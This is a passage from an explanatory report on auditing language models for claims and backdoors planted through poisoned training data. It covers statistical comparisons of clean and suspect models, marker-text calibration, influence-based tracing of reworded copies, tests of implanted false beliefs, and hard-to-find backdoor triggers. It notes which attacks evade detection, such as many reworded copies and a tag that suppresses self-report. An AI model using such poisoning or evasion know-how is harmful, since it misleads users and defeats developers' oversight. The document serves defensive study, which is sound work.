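| Clean model prefers the other name | 5 | 4 |

The clean model prefers the planted name in 11 of the 20 pairs (55%), and the suspect model prefers it in 15 (75%). With so few pairs, this 20-point rise is not strong evidence, although it is as large as most of the shifts that Graf and colleagues produced at their highest poison rate. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 34% to 74% for the clean model and from 53% to 89% for the suspect one.

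A more precise comparison uses only the six pairs on which the models disagree. Five of them moved towards the planted name and one moved away. If each were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time, so the result could easily be chance. With 200 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 50 to 10, which would happen by chance less than once in a million.

If a model chooses each name about half the time, the margin of error on its score is roughly 98/√n percentage points, where n is the number of pairs. That is 22 points with 20 pairs, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000. An auditor would need well over 1,000 pairs to detect the 2.6-point shift that remained after post-training. The auditor also has to use a different question for each pair, because 20 rewordings of one question are closer to a single test than to 20.

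Some pairs should be about unrelated subjects. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that implanting a claim in a model with 3 billion weights also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. These beliefs were more stable in a model with 8 billion weights. If a suspect model's answers have shifted as much on unrelated subjects as on the suspect one, the audit has found only a general difference between the two models, not evidence of a planted claim.

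Few developers have a version of their large model trained without the suspect text, but they can train small models with and without it. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four servers to train each model with 1.3 billion weights. But a small model may respond less to reworded copies than a large one would.

### Calibrating with marker texts

A ten-point shift is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how much a given number of copies would move this particular model. A developer can find out by adding harmless marker texts to the corpus before training, as the makers of *Hubble* did:

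1. Write several hundred short texts about invented people, places and products.
2. Randomly choose how often each will appear, for example 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.
3. Spread the copies through the training data as separate documents.
4. After training, run the same tests on the markers as on the suspect claims.

The markers with zero copies show how well the model does by guessing, and the others show how the effect grows with repetition. If the model's preference for a suspect claim falls between its preferences for markers with 16 and 64 copies, the planted text had about as much effect as 16 to 64 copies of a marker. If the test can't detect a marker that appeared 256 times, its failure to detect a suspect claim is very weak evidence that the claim wasn't amplified.

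Markers take up little space, and those in *Hubble* totaled only 79.9 million tokens. They should resemble the attacks the developer is worried about, so some should be reworded copies and others short comments under long articles. Markers about invented subjects have no competition from other text, so they will overstate the effect on a disputed claim unless the developer adds texts that contradict some of them.

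Exact-match scoring can miss part of the effect of repetition. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) gives three examples from a model with 1.3 billion weights, each scored from 0 to 1 by how many word sequences the model's answer shared with the reference answer. The score was 0.062 for a record that wasn't in the training data, 0.086 for one that appeared there once, and 0.499 for one that had near-copies there. Even the last answer wasn't an exact match, so a test that accepted only exact matches would have counted all three as failures.

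### Tracing an answer to a group of copies

Once an audit finds a suspicious preference, influence methods can help to identify the texts that caused it. They estimate how a model's output would change if a particular text had not been in the training data. The most direct method is to train many models on random parts of a corpus. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They defined the influence of a training text x on another text y as:

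influence(x → y) = average accuracy on y of models trained with x − average accuracy on y of models trained without x

This works well for a text that appears once, but badly for an amplified one. If a text has 100 copies, a model trained on a random quarter of the corpus without one particular copy will still see about 25 of the others, so any single copy appears to matter less as an attacker adds more. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-copies, Zhang and colleagues found that an article's measured influence on the model's prediction of that same article tended to fall as its number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39).

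In the bridge example, 100 of 109 documents give 1931, so the best prediction gives that year a probability of 91.7%. Deleting all 100 copies would lower this to zero, because the nine remaining documents all give 1913. Deleting one copy lowers it by less than 0.08 of a percentage point, so adding up 100 such effects would wrongly suggest a fall to only about 84%.

Adding up the effects of single documents has the opposite fault when documents are added, because it overestimates their combined effect. Adding one document that gives 1931 to the nine that give 1913 raises the probability of 1931 from 0 to 10%. Multiplying this by 100 predicts that 100 such documents would raise it by 1,000 percentage points, but the actual rise is 92.

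Influence functions estimate a text's effect from gradients, without retraining, but a group's score is still usually the sum of its members' scores. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that these estimates are suited to small changes to the data, and removing a group is a large change. It found that predicted and actual group effects were still correlated, so the scores can help rank groups even when the predicted effects are the wrong size.

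Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for every pair of texts in the group:

effect of removing the group ≈ sum of single effects + sum of pairwise interactions

For k identical copies, the first sum grows with k and the second with k². In six tests on small classifiers, the correction brought the estimates closer to the results of real retraining. It can still be far too small when one group supplies most of the evidence. In a version of the bridge example with a single adjustable weight, it lowers the predicted probability after deletion only from 84% to 81%.

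Removing the whole group at once and retraining small models is safer. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 single removals, because random variation between runs meant repeating everything 50 times. Testing one group with the same number of repeats would take 100 runs, 50 with the group and 50 without.

The auditor has to find the group first. An auditor can search a whole corpus by influence. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes scoring 365 million texts against the answers of a model with 8 billion weights. But reworded copies make the search much less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, each described in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. They checked how many of a fact's N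 documents each attribution method placed in its top N results.

| Method | One document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, an influence method | About 90% | Under 10% |
| EK-FAC, another influence method | 70% | 45% |

These results are for facts about invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value. Keyword search did well throughout, because each function had a unique name. It would do worse on a claim written in ordinary words.

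Influence methods miss documents partly because they score a text by its gradient, which shrinks once the model has learned the text. They also average over the whole document, although only a few of its tokens may state the fact. Yu and colleagues corrected for the shrinking gradient and scored each document by its strongest tokens. The share of documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods and settings.

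### How deeply the model holds a claim

A model that repeats a claim when asked may not rely on it anywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests for this. They implanted 24 false claims in separate copies of Llama 3.3, a finished model with 70 billion weights. For each claim, they generated 40,000 varied documents of about 500 tokens, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to obvious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

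One group of tests checked whether the model used the claim in other tasks. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In another group, the researchers challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

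Most of the claims held up. The warning lowered belief only slightly, and in debates the models often defended the claim with details from the synthetic documents. Giving a reasoning model up to 1,200 tokens to think made almost no difference. When the researchers put the claims in the prompt instead, the model used them in its work but often gave them up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found a similar contrast in a model with 8 billion weights. A false answer that survives a challenge is therefore more likely to come from the weights than from a retrieved page, though surviving a challenge doesn't prove that it did.

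Training had a weaker effect for the least plausible claims, and the effect depended on the question asked. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If an auditor used only one kind of question, that choice could determine whether they concluded that the model treated the law as true.

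Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true. Ordinary probes classed most of the implanted claims as true. Probes trained to recognise implanted falsehoods detected most of them, but missed all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it. Propaganda about recent events would probably be hard to detect this way.

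Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. For the more plausible claims, training repeatedly on fewer documents worked about as well as training once on many. For one of the least plausible, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the model saw 2,000 documents 20 times each instead of 40,000 once. Variety in the documents mattered most for indirect questions. Models trained only on rewordings of a single description answered direct questions about as well as the others, but used the claim less in their reasoning. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no clear difference.

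These numbers come from fine-tuning in which half the documents supported one claim, so they aren't thresholds for pretraining. The tests also have a more basic limit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is about as hard as checking whether it holds any belief, since the model may be playing a role or reacting to the context.

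An audit should also include questions only loosely related to the original subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting political shift was weaker on less closely related questions but still affected the models' behaviour on other tasks.

### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

All of these tests require the auditor to suspect something specific, and a backdoor gives little reason for suspicion. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

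Asking the model what it has recently learned doesn't reliably work either. Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document teaching a false claim, and excluded the tag itself from the training loss. This was meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations, but it also almost entirely removed the model's ability to say what it had recently learned. A longer interview by a second model sometimes uncovered the claim. Asking about "surprising beliefs" sometimes did too, though probably because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often. These models still gave the false answer to direct questions without the tag. A true backdoor would be harder for an auditor to find, because the model would give the false answer only when the trigger was present.

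The corpus is a better place than the model to look for a backdoor trigger, because the poisoned documents have to share it. A developer can search for rare phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents and check whether similar or abnormal text follows them. In a web corpus, product codes, names and boilerplate would cause many false alarms. A model that passes every other test in the audit could still have a backdoor.

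### Removing a planted claim

The easiest remedy is more training on clean data. It worked fairly well against the brand preference in larger models, but results for backdoors conflict. Graf and colleagues compared scores only before and after a single round of fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the preference would return during later training.

A developer could also train the model on many documents that state the correct claim. Slocum and colleagues used this method to replace true beliefs with false ones. It should work at least as well for replacing false beliefs with true ones, although they didn't test that. Their models mentioned the implanted subject more often than before, sometimes in unrelated conversations. Mixing in web pages and using the tag reduced this but didn't eliminate it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that implanting a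 claim through synthetic documents also made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. These side effects might be acceptable for one important claim, but correcting thousands could damage the model.

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model's weights and leave the rest intact. The main risk is that the model stops stating a claim but still stores it, so that later training brings it back. To test for this, a developer can apply unlearning to 100 planted claims, retrain the model on 50 of them, and test it on the other 50. The developer also retrains a clean model on the same 50 claims for comparison. If the treated model states the other 50 claims more often than the clean one does, the information was still in its weights. *Hubble* offers its models for this kind of research because their known repeat counts let researchers check whether a text with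 256 copies is harder to remove than one with four. It is still unclear how well unlearning works on a claim that a model learned from thousands of reworded copies.

Retraining without the planted text is the most reliable remedy and by far the most expensive. It keeps the planted content from resurfacing only if the developer finds every version of the text, including near-copies that an exact search misses. If the text entered only near the end of pretraining, the developer can retrain from a version of the model saved before that point. If the text is spread through the whole corpus, no clean saved version exists.

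Developers can also use marker texts to test a remedy. They can try it on some of the markers first, continue ordinary training, and then check whether those markers come back.
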